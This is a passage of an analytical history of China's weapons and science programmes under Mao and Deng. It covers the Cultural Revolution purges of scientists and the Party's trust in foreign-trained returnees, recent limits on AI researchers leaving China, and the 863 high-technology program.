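The famine gave the programme's opponents their best argument. Officials responsible for the defence industries wanted to pause work on nuclear weapons and make conventional ones. Those responsible for defence research replied that stopping halfway would waste what they had achieved. Some leaders in charge of the economy wanted to wait until it had partly recovered. Jiao and Sun quote one participant as later saying that it would be wrong to think these people had no case.

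The argument reached a crisis point in the summer of 1961, when leaders met at the seaside resort of Beidaihe. Nie argued for continuing the programme, and Zhou agreed that China needed its own missiles and nuclear weapons to stop an enemy from using them against it. On 20 August Nie made his case to Mao in a written report, and Mao supported him. The Central Committee had already ordered stronger support for the nuclear industry on 16 July, ten days after the Politburo approved the Fourteen Articles, which eased political pressure on scientists. In October General Zhang Aiping inspected the factories and laboratories and reported that a bomb was possible in 1964 if the programme got what it needed.

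Foreign Minister Chen Yi insisted that China could do without trousers but not without the bomb. He and the programme's other supporters won partly because few people could take part in the argument. The public on the mainland knew almost nothing about the programme. In Hong Kong, then a British colony, the newspaper owner and novelist Louis Cha could write that China should put its economy first, but pro-Beijing newspapers there attacked him fiercely.

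### The Special Commission

In November 1962 the Party set up a fifteen-member Central Special Commission, chaired by Zhou, to oversee the weapons programme. Nie could give orders to the nuclear ministry, but the Lanzhou plant also needed uninterrupted electricity, water and steam, and other departments had their own plans for those supplies. Because Zhou headed the government, a minister who might have argued with Nie would have found it much harder to refuse the commission's decisions.

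Enriched uranium was among the scarcest things in China, and its scarcity helped delay the nuclear submarine. The navy and the nuclear ministry had teams designing the submarine from 1958, and by June 1960 they had a first draft of the reactor. But the reactor would need enriched uranium, the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was not yet running, and the bomb and the missiles had priority. The state left the submarine out of its construction plans but kept a small design team working.

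By the summer of 1965 Lanzhou was in operation and China had tested two bombs. The nuclear ministry asked experts to review a revised design, then sent it to the Commission in July. The Commission soon approved it and called for a working prototype on land by 1970. In August it approved the type of submarine, the site and the timetable, which the nuclear ministry had prepared with the shipbuilding ministry. Builders broke ground in September. The project had been left out of the construction plans for five years, then went from formal proposal to groundbreaking in about two months. The official history presents this as a success and presumably leaves out proposals that the Commission rejected.

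Zhou controlled the first bomb test even more closely. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the Commission set up a command department in April 1964 under Zhang Aiping, who reported directly to Zhou. A special telephone line linked the test site to Zhou's office. In September the Commission spent two days debating whether to test in October or wait.

### What the programme produced

| Date | Event | Time since the first bomb |
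|---|---|---|
| 16 October 1964 | First atomic bomb, on a tower at Lop Nur | – |
| 27 October 1966 | A missile carries a live nuclear warhead to the test area | 24 months |
| 28 December 1966 | First hydrogen bomb test | 26 months |
| 17 June 1967 | A full hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft | 32 months |
| 24 April 1970 | First satellite | 66 months |

China usually boasts that it went from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in 32 months, from October 1964 to June 1967. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Hui Zhang, 2024) counts the December 1966 explosion as the first hydrogen bomb test, which shortens the gap to 26 months. By either count, China was faster than the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or France. France took about eight years, from 1960 to 1968.

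The 32-month interval makes the programme look somewhat faster than it was, because it measures the time between explosions and leaves out earlier research. Chinese physicists also knew from the start that a hydrogen bomb could work, which the Americans had not known. About twenty of the 32 months had passed before the Cultural Revolution began in mid-1966, so most of the work took place under the protection that Nie and Zhou had arranged.

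### The missile that Red Guards did not launch

In an extract from his memoirs published in a magazine in 1985, Nie describes a careful process that ended with Mao and Zhou authorising the missile test of October 1966. An American journalist instead wrote in a newspaper piece of November 2014 that Red Guards, the militant students of the Cultural Revolution, had launched a nuclear missile over populated areas, perhaps without permission. Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, traces the journalist's story to a case study of China's nuclear command system. The case study's only reference for the story is the extract from Nie's memoirs.

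The missile flew over populated areas because China, unlike the United States, had no ocean range to use. On 11 March 1966, before the Red Guards existed, Zhou chaired the meeting that approved the flight. He admitted there that if the worst happened, it would be a crime against the Chinese people. Mao authorised the test, Nie supervised it, and the missile scientist Qian Xuesen vouched that it was technically feasible.

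The programme's leaders had a different worry, that Red Guards would delay the weapons. Red Guards had begun to seize trains all over the country, and a train was due to carry the warheads from Qinghai to the test site. The managers in Qinghai telephoned Zhou and begged him to keep the Red Guards away from it. Nie also feared for the coming hydrogen bomb test, and asked Zhou to ban wall posters, mass protests and "struggle sessions" (public denunciations) inside the nuclear complex. Kulacki finds no sign that the radicals tried to speed up work on the weapons.

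Kulacki bases his correction on state-authorised Chinese histories, and he concedes that outsiders cannot check them against the archives. Historians abroad have faced the same problem since 1988, when *China Builds the Bomb*, Lewis and Xue's engineering history of the programme, appeared. But the case study offers no document that contradicts Kulacki, and it misreads the one it cites.

### Where the shield failed

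In August 1966 Zhou drew up a list of people to protect from the Red Guards, and Mao approved it. Later accounts credit the list with saving Qian Xuesen and a few other scientists. The following month Zhou told a mass meeting that advanced experiments must not be delayed. In March 1967 he and Nie asked Mao to put defence research under military control, and Mao agreed.

By then the missile and space ministry had split into two factions, each claiming to follow Mao. The 9.15 faction consisted mainly of political officials, and the 9.16 faction mainly of scientists and technicians. In January 1967, the 9.16 faction seized control of the ministry. In September Zhou met the leaders of both factions and told them to stop fighting, but they continued.

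On 8 June 1968 the factions fought at Nanyuan, in southern Beijing, and attackers beat the missile engineer Yao Tongbin to death. Yang Guoyu, an officer in charge of military control at one of the ministry's academies, wrote in his diary that members of 9.15 had killed him. Savina, who relies on the diary, writes that the killing shocked Zhou into ordering state protection for key scientists and technicians. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the list of August 1966 already covered them. The list may have protected only a few eminent people, and the 1968 order a wider group. If so, an engineer as important as Yao had gone nearly two years without formal protection.

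Zhao Jiuzhang, the satellite's designer, killed himself the same year. He had revived the project at the end of 1964 by arguing that satellites and long-range missiles would help each other's development. The Special Commission put the Academy in charge of building the satellite and made him chief designer. In 1966 Red Guards denounced him as a reactionary, and Savina holds them responsible for his suicide. His successor, Sun Jiadong, had to step aside before the launch. Savina also reports that the ministry sent 9,710 of its satellite workers to military farms and another 1,538 to a school for political re-education.

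The weapons base in Qinghai suffered most. According to a widely repeated count, more than 4,000 people there had been persecuted by September 1971, of whom over 310 were permanently disabled, more than 40 killed themselves and five were executed. Tong Zhao writes that between 1969 and 1971 roughly 80 per cent of managers in the nuclear programme's research and production facilities were persecuted, along with about 90 per cent of senior and middle-ranking technical staff, but he names no source. The archives are closed, so both sets of figures are best read as rough indications of a very large purge. The base's director, Wu Jilin, was among the dead. Investigators locked up Wei Shijie and many of his colleagues and accused them of belonging to secret assassination and sabotage groups that did not exist.

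At the Academy of Sciences, which had much less military importance, 131 of 170 senior scientists (77 per cent) suffered violence or humiliation, according to a study that Savina cites. The categories differ, so the comparison cannot show that Qinghai was worse, but it gives no support to the idea that nuclear work still protected people by 1969. The Qinghai purge also came after the Party had moved to disband the Red Guards, and two years after it had put defence research under the army, so it cannot be explained as a mob breaking into a protected programme.

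Nie could not help. Radical leaders attacked him repeatedly from 1967, and he lost his post at the defence science commission in 1969. Qian Sanqiang, who had taught Mao about uranium, spent years in labour camps.

### Did the Cultural Revolution help or hinder?

When the satellite reached orbit in April 1970, the *People's Daily* called it an important result of the Cultural Revolution. The Party dropped that claim after it condemned the Cultural Revolution in 1981. Its first full history of the space programme, published in 1986, said that political chaos had held the work back, and blamed Lin Biao, once Mao's chosen successor, and the Gang of Four, the radicals around Mao's wife. In the official version that followed, Zhou and Nie saved the satellite from them. Jiao and Sun now offer the whole programme as a lesson for competition in fields including artificial intelligence.

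Writers nostalgic for Mao have revived the 1970 version on websites such as Utopia. They say that Mao's vision and the open participation of ordinary people produced the satellite, and that Deng's reforms later handed science to an elite. The space historian Li Chengzhi and two colleagues make a more careful case, accepting that the Cultural Revolution did harm but pointing out that China developed its first intercontinental missiles and several rockets in those years, and that later programmes built on them.

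Li is right that the work continued, but the main decisions came earlier. Mao decided in 1955 to build the bomb, the Commission dates from 1962, and Zhou's meeting approved the missile test in March 1966. Planners at a 1965 conference had picked 1970 for the satellite launch. The launch met that date, but engineers had to give up much of Zhao Jiuzhang's scientific equipment because they were short of time and resources and under orders to beat Japan into space. Japan launched first, in February 1970. The Chinese satellite broadcast the anthem "The East Is Red" and was bright enough to see from the ground, and some called it a "political satellite".

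The damage is clearer in the case of the submarine reactor. Two years after construction began, the builders had finished only the earth and rock work for the main building and none of the fourteen main laboratories. Work sped up after Mao sent in troops to help in July 1968, and the prototype was ready in April 1970. This account comes from an official history, and officials had every reason to blame the Cultural Revolution, but the claim that construction stalled is at least concrete.

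The official version is also evasive about Mao. He approved the protective measures, but he also started the upheaval that made them necessary. Blaming Lin Biao and the Gang of Four allows the Party to keep him as the programme's founder. The nostalgic writers have the better evidence on the death of Yao Tongbin. They say that official accounts unfairly blamed the rebels for his murder, and Yang's diary supports them, since it attributes the killing to the faction of political officials.

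### Control through secrecy and command

The Party gave up some political control to get the bomb. Wang argues that from January 1955 it judged scientists less by class and loyalty and more by whether they could make the weapon work. Before Zhou approved the missile test, the leaders heard from every main technical institute on whether the test could succeed.

But scientists in the programme had less freedom than their colleagues outside it in many other ways. Many abandoned the research they cared about because the state wanted them to do other work. They lived in guarded settlements and could tell outsiders little about their work, and many of their children took jobs in the same system. The army never told the soldiers who supported the tests at Lop Nur about the danger of radiation. When some of these soldiers later sought medical care and appealed in public, the authorities treated them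 as a threat to stability and silenced them.

This meant the Party could relax its political demands on its weapons scientists and lose very little control over them. A physicist in Qinghai had no audience for criticism, unlike a professor in Beijing, who could reach students and newspapers. A warhead was no use to him either, because only Mao and Zhou could order anyone to fire it.

The bargain's serious weakness for the scientists was that their safety depended on a few men at the top. Their isolation kept rivals and Red Guards at a distance, but it also cut them off from help. In 1957 Zhang Jinfu had been able to plead with Mao for the Academy's senior staff. When the purge reached Qinghai in 1969, Nie was himself in disgrace and poorly placed to do the same.

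## How the Party decided which foreign-trained scientists to trust

Most of the scientists who led the weapons programme had studied in countries that the Party regarded as enemies. Before 1949 China could train few nuclear physicists or rocket engineers, so ambitious students went abroad, above all to the United States and Britain. After American and British troops fought Chinese troops in Korea, the programme needed people with doctorates from universities such as Michigan and Edinburgh, but those degrees also made them suspect.

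In 1999 the government gave a medal to 23 scientists for their work on the bombs, the missiles and the satellite. Eighteen of them had studied at Western universities: ten in the United States, five in Britain, two in Germany and one in France. Of the other five, Sun Jiadong had trained at a Soviet air force academy, Chen Fangyun had worked at a British radio company, and Zhou Guangzhao had worked at the Soviet-led nuclear institute in Dubna, near Moscow. Only Yu Min and Qian Ji had neither studied nor worked abroad. The most useful figure for the question of trust is the eighteen who studied in the West, or nineteen with Chen, because a Soviet education counted in a scientist's favour in the 1950s. The medal went to leaders, though, so these figures don't describe the programme's ordinary staff, many of whom were young graduates of Chinese universities.

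The Party's first evidence about the returnees, before it opened a file on any of them, was that they had come back. *The economic lives of American-trained Chinese scientists* (Xin Wang, 2020) reports that about 5,000 Chinese students were in the United States in 1949 and that fewer than half chose to return. An official count from 1956 lists 1,536 senior intellectuals who had arrived from Western countries since August 1949, including 1,041 from America.

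Some foreign-trained scientists had suffered for their political sympathies. American immigration officers arrested the chemist Huang Pao-tung in 1951 for his part in an association of Chinese scientific workers, and sent him to Ellis Island. He sailed home in 1955 with his wife, the physicist Feng Zhiliu, and their joint income fell to about a fifth of what they had earned in Princeton. These sacrifices made it less likely that they were spies.

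### What trust consisted of

The Party still checked scientists' backgrounds, using the personnel file that superiors kept on each state employee. The file, which the employee could not normally read, recorded the family's class background, relatives abroad, foreign study and past associations. Officials reviewed it before assigning anyone to secret work. The Thought Remolding campaign of 1951–52 added to these files. Scientists wrote autobiographies and self-criticisms, which officials could compare with what colleagues said about them.

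Officials also worked beside the scientists. At the Academy of Sciences, Zhang Jinfu served as Party secretary alongside the president, Guo Moruo. The nuclear physicist Qian Sanqiang was a vice minister in the nuclear ministry, under ministers who had made their careers in the Party. The missile academy belonged to the army, where political commissars share command with officers. This arrangement let scientists settle technical questions while the Party kept control of appointments. It sometimes worked in the scientists' favor, as when Zhang persuaded Mao to spare some of them in 1957.

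Secrecy cut scientists off from the foreign colleagues whose ties to them had made the Party suspicious. Wang Ganchang, a physicist with a Berlin doctorate and an international reputation, joined the bomb project in 1961 and worked under a false name for the next seventeen years.

Leaving the country required permission, and officials seem to have decided case by case. Xin Wang describes three scientists at the Academy who wanted to go:

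- Min Naida, a pioneer of Chinese computing with a West German wife, got the State Council's approval in 1957 to work in East Berlin, and then took German citizenship.
- Tang Shoubo, an electronics researcher unhappy with his pay and with political life, wrote repeatedly to the British embassy. The authorities let him leave for Malaysia in May 1959. When he reached Singapore he gave a speech saying that he could not bear life in China.
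- Shi Lvji, a biophysicist, wrote twice to Zhou Enlai and never got out.

The Party paid its returnees badly at first. A 1954 survey by the Academy found that Yang Chengzong, later a leading figure in China's uranium work, could clothe his family only by selling research apparatus he had brought home. Pay improved with the concessions of 1956. The most senior scientists then earned 450 yuan a month, compared with Zhou's 581. Huang and Feng earned 207 and 177, paid about eight yuan in rent and got free medical care. In 1957 Qian Xuesen, Hua Luogeng and another returnee each won a science prize of 10,000 yuan, about four years of Huang's salary.

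No contract or law protected any of this. In 1957 newspapers attacked the monthly allowance for Academy members, and many members gave it up. Huang's salary stayed at 207 yuan until 1982. He could in principle choose where to work, but he went where the State Council's personnel bureau sent him. He later wrote that he did this partly because he did not want to offend the leadership. He then changed research direction several times to suit national needs. He complained that he had achieved nothing academically in more than ten years, while his former classmates in America had published many papers.

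Admitting a scientist as a member was the Party's highest sign of confidence in him, and it also placed him under Party discipline. Qian Sanqiang joined in 1954, a year before he explained uranium to Mao. Qian Xuesen joined within about four years of returning to China.

### Two men named Qian

Qian Xuesen and Qian Weichang, who were not close relatives, both worked with the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán at the California Institute of Technology and did early research on rockets. Qian Weichang, who had taken his doctorate in Toronto, returned to China in 1946 and became a professor at Tsinghua University, then one of its vice presidents. Qian Xuesen stayed in America and advised its military until 1950, when the American authorities accused him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. They kept him from leaving for five years.

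Qian Xuesen seemed a greater risk than Qian Weichang, since he had held an American clearance and worked on American weapons. Yet he was running the missile academy a year after he returned in October 1955. The Party labelled Qian Weichang a rightist in 1957, and he lost his vice presidency. He kept a professorship, reportedly because Mao wanted him to go on teaching.

Their fields do not explain the difference. Qian Weichang was an expert in mechanics who knew about rockets, and China had very few such people. If scarce knowledge had been enough, the Party would have put him in the missile programme too. The young physicist Fang Lizhi was already doing secret nuclear work when he was purged.

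Patrons explain more of the difference between Qian Xuesen and Qian Weichang. Zhou had raised Qian Xuesen's case in negotiations with the Americans at Geneva, and the Party had presented his return as a victory over Washington, so purging him would have been an embarrassment. In the missile programme he answered to Nie Rongzhen, who needed him. Qian Weichang answered to Jiang Nanxiang, Tsinghua's president and Party secretary, and disagreed with him about how to run the university.

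Qian Weichang's public disagreement with the Party probably ruined him. He criticised the Soviet model of engineering education that Tsinghua had adopted, and wanted professors to have more say in running the university. Both were complaints about Party authority, made in the months when Mao was inviting complaints. Qian Xuesen's best-known public statement of the period helped the Party. In 1958 he published a calculation that sunlight could in theory support grain harvests many times larger than China's, which lent some scientific credibility to the inflated claims of the Great Leap Forward.

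Differences in what the two men said therefore fit their careers best, but they are hard to separate from differences in patronage. The missile scientist worked in a closed institute, where he had little occasion to argue about how universities were run, and with Nie's support he had less to complain about. Two careers are too few to show which mattered more. But the Party was not simply ranking people by their contact with America, because on that measure it would have purged the missile scientist instead.

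### When foreign study became evidence of spying

During the Cultural Revolution, investigators judged scientists' loyalty by their foreign contacts. They treated many researchers with American or British degrees as spies, including people the Party had urged to come home. They needed no new evidence, because personnel files already listed the researchers' foreign degrees, foreign friends and the dates of every stay abroad.

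Huang's life shows how easily the same facts could come to look suspicious. After his return, he wrote to Chinese acquaintances abroad as a political task, urging them to follow him. Ten years later, letters to America were grounds for suspicion. An American missionary body had paid his bail in 1951, which a hostile investigator could have read as sponsorship. In 1968 Huang wrote accounts of what he had earned in the United States and why he had joined his institute. Xin Wang does not say who asked for them, but political investigators were demanding such statements all over China that year.

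Earlier vetting gave scientists little protection during the Cultural Revolution. An official who had cleared a scientist in 1956 might himself be under attack by 1967, and his decision to clear the scientist then counted against them both. Zhou Enlai's protection list of August 1966 covered only a few of the most eminent scientists.

The flow of returnees had collapsed long before. Xin Wang finds that only a few people came back after the Anti-Rightist Campaign began in 1957. The campaign may not be the only reason, since the scientists most eager to return had probably already done so.

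### Paying people to come home

China reopened overseas study in 1978, and most of its best students then stayed abroad. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, according to SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from a Stanford research centre. The government began a series of recruitment schemes in 2006. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, followed in 2008 and offered grants and senior posts to scientists working abroad. The Party's Organization Department, which also vets officials for promotion, ran the plan.

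US investigators began to treat undisclosed membership in the plan as a possible sign of espionage or fraud, and from 2018 Chinese institutions no longer advertised the plan by name.

The share of more recent doctoral graduates staying in America has fallen to about 83 per cent. It is hard to tell how much of that fall the recruitment schemes caused. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) attributes the departures to larger research budgets in China and a more hostile American government, and either could have brought people home without a recruitment scheme.

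AI researchers have been slower to return to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions, while only ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities. But a few recent returnees have been very senior. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* reports that Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, took over ByteDance's model research in February 2025. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent that December, and by July 2026, aged about 28, he was in charge of all its foundation models.

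China also depends less on returnees than it used to. The Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers up to April 2026 and found that more than half had never held a position outside China. The equivalent figure for the founders of the weapons programme was two in 23. Chinese officials now worry more about which researchers to allow abroad than about which to admit.

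### The new limits on leaving

Until 2002, ordinary Chinese citizens had to pass a "political examination" to get a passport (Human Rights Watch 2025). Officials and managers of state companies never fully escaped that system. *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy* (Nye and Sun 2026) describes internal rules under which they hand their passports to the personnel department and ask for them back for each trip. The extension of these methods to private AI companies is new.

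The travel restrictions began early in 2025, when the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* lists the reported reasons as data leaks, theft of technology and poaching. Other press reports, which relied on unnamed sources, described DeepSeek employees surrendering their passports and officials screening the company's prospective investors.

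In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that certain founders, researchers and executives at firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not by rank or employer. Neither company nor the industry ministry replied to Bloomberg's questions. In September, Bloomberg added that some spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). The extension to families has a precedent. In the early 2010s, Nye and Sun note, the Party removed senior officials whose wives and children had emigrated, on the theory that a family abroad showed disloyalty and gave foreigners a means of pressure.

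The best-known individual case, that of Manus, is better documented, though only in part. Manus, which makes AI agents, had moved its registration and about forty core engineers from China to Singapore before the American company Meta bought it for $2 billion. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities reportedly summoned two of its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April China's planning agency publicly ordered the two companies to undo the sale. The report of the exit bans comes from the Financial Times, which Bloomberg and Nye and Sun both cite.

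Some exit bans now also have a published legal basis. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates Order 841, which took effect on 15 September. The order allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. This ban has no stated time limit, while others in the same article last from six months to three years. Officials need not inform the person if doing so could affect national security, so an engineer might first learn of a ban at the airport.

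*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports the immigration authority's assurance that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear. That is probably true for most people. Order 841 applies only when there has been a violation, but the approval system that Bloomberg describes applies to people who have not been accused of anything.

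More acts may come to count as violations. On 16 October two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, including advanced models and autonomous agents, to the list of restricted or banned exports, according to CNews, a Russian technology site that draws on Reuters. If the draft took effect, an engineer who helped a foreign partner install a powerful Chinese model without a licence could face an exit ban as well as a penalty for the export.

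### Whether the limits keep people

The limits probably keep the people already on the list in China. A founder with a company, a family and a passport application in Beijing cannot easily leave for California. The limits also give the authorities some protection against the loss they fear most, a senior engineer taking the details of an unreleased model to a competitor.

The losses are among people whom officials have not yet listed. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes founders who set up in Singapore from the start, some with little more than an idea, and give up the state grants available at home. Several recent arrivals gave the reported limits on relatives as a reason not to return. "It's suffocating there," one said. But these people had already left, and they had other motives. One company's managers thought investors would value it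 ten to fifteen times higher in America than in China, and Chinese AI firms were in a price war.

Nobody has yet published figures that separate the effect of the travel limits from that of these commercial pressures. Researchers were still returning to China in 2026, and at least one former OpenAI researcher joined Tencent around the middle of the year. Many of them must have decided to return before the limits became widely known, so return rates in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence of the limits' effect.

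China will most likely keep most of its established AI researchers and lose some of the younger, more mobile ones. More than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers trained entirely in China, so that loss would hurt the country less than losing Qian Xuesen would have hurt it under Mao. The loss would matter more if Chinese companies fell behind again and needed people who had learned the latest methods in American laboratories. Those people would have to decide whether to enter a country that might not let them or their children leave.

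## How Deng's reforms and the 863 Program gave scientists more room

The Party told scientists in 1956 and again in 1962 that it trusted them, but went back on its word both times. Deng Xiaoping gave them the same assurance after he returned to the leadership in 1977. Mao had died the year before and could no longer overrule him, and this time the Party also changed some of its rules.

### Who counted as a worker

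In Mao's last years, universities had admitted students mainly on the recommendation of their workplaces, which let officials reward political loyalty. The Gang of Four had made a hero of an applicant who handed in a blank examination paper. Competitive entrance examinations returned in late 1977. The Party also rejected its 1971 verdict that most teachers and other intellectuals had a bourgeois outlook. In *Speech At the National Conference On Education*, Deng (1978) counted both changes as achievements but said people were hoping for faster progress.

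The National Science Conference opened in Beijing on 18 March 1978. Our China Story's *China's National Science Conference held in Beijing* counts 5,586 delegates, aged 22 to 90. China had tested a nuclear weapon three days earlier, and the state magazine Peking Review (1978) said the test added lustre to the occasion.

In *Speech At the Opening Ceremony of the National Conference On Science*, Deng (1978) said that science was a productive force, like machinery or labour, and that scientists who served socialism were therefore working people. This mattered a good deal in a Marxist state, because campaigns against scientists had relied on treating them as members of a hostile class. Deng was telling Party officials that scientists were not such a class.

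He also made promises that scientists could check. They would have at least five-sixths of their working time for research, and would not have to read piles of political theory or attend irrelevant meetings. Directors would run their institutes, and Party committees were to give them "a free hand" and judge research plans and papers by scientists' opinions. Deng offered to serve as the scientists' director of support services. But directors still worked under their Party committees, which remained in charge of political direction and staff assignments.

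Deng kept the political label "white" but limited it to people who opposed the Party and socialism, so nobody could use it against someone only for studying hard. That definition would have protected the mathematician Chen Jingrun in 1958, but probably not the physicist Fang Lizhi, who had criticised the Party.

The Party removed the rightist label from most of those who had received it, but it never quite admitted that the purge, which Deng had helped direct, had been wrong. In its 1981 resolution on its history, the Party maintained that the campaign had been necessary but had gone too far.

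Scientists could also go abroad again. In 1979 the Chinese-American physicist Tsung-Dao Lee started a program that placed Chinese graduate students in American physics departments. Lerch writes that American physicists began another program in 1983 to bring Chinese scientists into American laboratories after the disruption of the Cultural Revolution.

### Making institutes earn their living

In March 1985, Deng told another science conference that people no longer disputed his two claims from 1978 (Deng, 1985, *The Reform of the System For Managing Science and Technology*). The remaining problem was that research had too little to do with the economy. The state gave institutes a fixed allowance, and factories could take over their inventions without paying, so an institute gained little by inventing something a factory could use.

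On 13 March the Party's Central Committee issued a decision to change this. The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted its admission that the existing system suffered "serious defects" that wasted the abilities of scientists and engineers. CIA's *China's Science and Technology Reforms* (1985), a memo written two weeks later, sets out the main changes:

- Over three to five years, institutes doing applied research and development would lose much of their state funding. They would have to live on contracts, consulting and joint ventures.
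- Basic research would get money from new science funds, while work on subjects such as public health would keep its state allowance.
- Directors would gain more power over plans, spending, staff and rewards, and project leaders could choose their own teams.
- Technology became a commodity, with a price that buyer and seller negotiated.
- Scientists could take suitable side jobs.

Some scientists acted before they had permission. In April 1984 Wan Runnan, an engineer at the Academy of Sciences, and several colleagues founded Stone, which The Ideas Letter calls China's first private computer company. Stone soon did better than state projects at making software for typing Chinese characters, and ministries were among its first customers.

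The 1985 decision freed institutes from planners by making them depend on customers. This suited an engineer with a product to sell better than a theoretical physicist. Lu Jiaxi, the Academy's president, hoped to shed one third to two thirds of its 118 institutes. Basic researchers feared for the long-term future of their fields, and the Central Committee tried to reassure them by promising steady progress in basic science. Higher authorities gave institute directors more power but continued to appoint them.

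The CIA expected slow progress, noting that some officials objected to markets on principle and others felt threatened by younger, better-educated staff. Scientists also needed housing permits to change jobs. Early in 1987 the State Council acknowledged that research was still largely cut off from production, and it urged industrial institutes to join enterprises. Its *Decision of the State Council Concerning the Deepening of the Reform* (1996) claimed that the reforms had broken up the old closed system. The council was judging its own policy both times, so its 1987 admission is easier to believe than its later praise.

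### A letter through the back door

One evening in February 1986, the radio engineer Chen Fangyun went to see the optics specialist Wang Daheng. According to Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, they talked through the night and agreed that China needed its own high-technology plan. The nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang and the satellite engineer Yang Jiachi joined them in signing a letter to Deng. All four had worked on the bombs, missiles or satellites.

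The four scientists were reacting to plans abroad. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a project to shoot down nuclear missiles with lasers and other new weapons. Western Europe had begun a joint technology programme called Eureka, and *863计划* (Liu, 2019) also lists a ten-year Japanese plan. The scientists proposed that China follow the most important new technologies with the people and money it could afford, without trying to match the foreign programmes. They proposed this because China could not import the newest technologies and might never catch up if it waited ten or fifteen years to grow richer.

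The letter reached Deng through Wang Daheng's assistant, Zhang Hong, who was Deng's son-in-law. The Beijing Institute of Technology (2023) describes this as going in by the back door. The letter was dated 3 March, and on 5 March Deng wrote on it that the matter was very important and needed a quick decision. He told Premier Zhao Ziyang to discuss it with experts. The programme's name, 863, comes from the year and month of the letter. As in the 1950s, scientists did best when they could reach the top leader.

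Working out the details took another six months, during which the State Council held seven meetings and consulted more than two hundred experts. The Politburo then approved a programme of fifteen themes covering biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Some Chinese lists call the laser field "advanced defence technology", which better describes its purpose. Marine technology was added in 1996.

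When planners asked Wang Ganchang how much money the programme needed, he was silent for a long time and then suggested 200 million yuan a year. The leadership approved 10 billion, to be spent over about fifteen years. Kankanews points out that the total equalled a twentieth of all government spending in 1986, but the average annual cost was closer to a third of one per cent of that spending.

The scientists may not have received all of it. CERNET (2001), the site of China's education and research network, quotes a science ministry official who put total spending over the first fifteen years at 5.7 billion yuan. The official may have left out defence work, but he does not explain the difference. Even his lower figure averages 380 million yuan a year, almost twice what Wang had asked for.

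### Who chose the projects

China usually funded research through "departmental cutting", in which the government divided the money among ministries, each ministry divided its share among departments, and each department divided its share among units. An official told one researcher that about 80 per cent of the normal budget for integrated circuits stayed inside the organisation that received it. A better laboratory under another ministry had little chance of getting funded.

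Zhi and Pearson explain in *China's Hybrid Adaptive Bureaucracy* how 863 avoided this. The finance ministry sent money to a steering committee under the State Council, which passed it to the chief scientist in each field, who passed it to the researchers. A committee of scientists ran each field, and smaller groups of them ran the themes within it. They decided which projects to fund and could sign contracts directly with an institute without going through its ministry. Two offices handled the paperwork. Officials sometimes tried to influence decisions through these offices, but in the early years they failed.

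The arrangement lasted about five years in its original form.

| Years | What the scientists decided | What officials decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1991 | Projects and funding | Routine administration |
| 1992–2000 | Technical questions on ordinary projects | Funding and choices for 38 new "special projects"; growing influence over the rest |
| 2001–2005 | Nothing final; they advised | Every project, with approval at each level up to the minister |
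| 2006–2014 | Nothing final; the theme groups had gone | Every project, through nine stages |

In 1987 the State Council put the committees in charge of both "administration" and technical decisions. The first change came in 1992, when it dropped "administration" from the rules. From 1994 the special projects received more than half the budget, and in 1998 the State Science and Technology Commission, which managed the programme, became a ministry.

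Officials justified taking over by arguing that Deng had said in 1991 that high technology should lead to industry, and that they understood industry better than "ivory tower" scientists did. The programme did produce more prototypes and patents from 1994. A retired official told Zhi and Pearson more bluntly that his colleagues' thinking was "we invest, so we should decide."

In *The Evolution of China's National Energy RD&D Programs*, Zhi, Su and colleagues (2013) found a similar decline in scientists' influence over energy research, which they attributed to demand for commercial products and to managers who would not tolerate risk. This makes it less likely that 863 was a special case, though the two studies share a lead researcher.

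### Electric cars for the Olympics

The best-documented 863 project dates from the years after the scientists had lost control. In 2007 Wan Gang, an expert on electric vehicles who did not belong to the Communist Party, became science minister. President Hu Jintao had called for "indigenous innovation", a term no one had clearly defined, and Beijing was about to host the Olympics, which it had promised would be green. Wan put 7.5 billion yuan into research on electric and other new-energy vehicles and spread it over 432 companies, universities and institutes. The research became the programme's largest special project.

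Writing the guidelines for proposals took four steps. A group of scientists suggested demonstration vehicles for the Games, and a special office checked whether the idea was feasible. The finance department revised the budget and sent the plan back. Another office then submitted it to Wan, who could return it for more changes. Researchers could send in proposals only after that. One group of officials judged the technology and another judged the cost, and one interviewee complained that "the Division of Budget does not understand the technology at all."

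Wan could also speed up approval. The Olympic demonstration was approved in less than a month, while other projects needed more than two hundred days. Zhi and Pearson, citing the writer Levi Tillemann, report that the team finished only with great difficulty and that the vehicles were of doubtful quality. China later became the world's largest producer of electric cars, but subsidies for buyers and competition among private companies also contributed, so 863 deserves only part of the credit.

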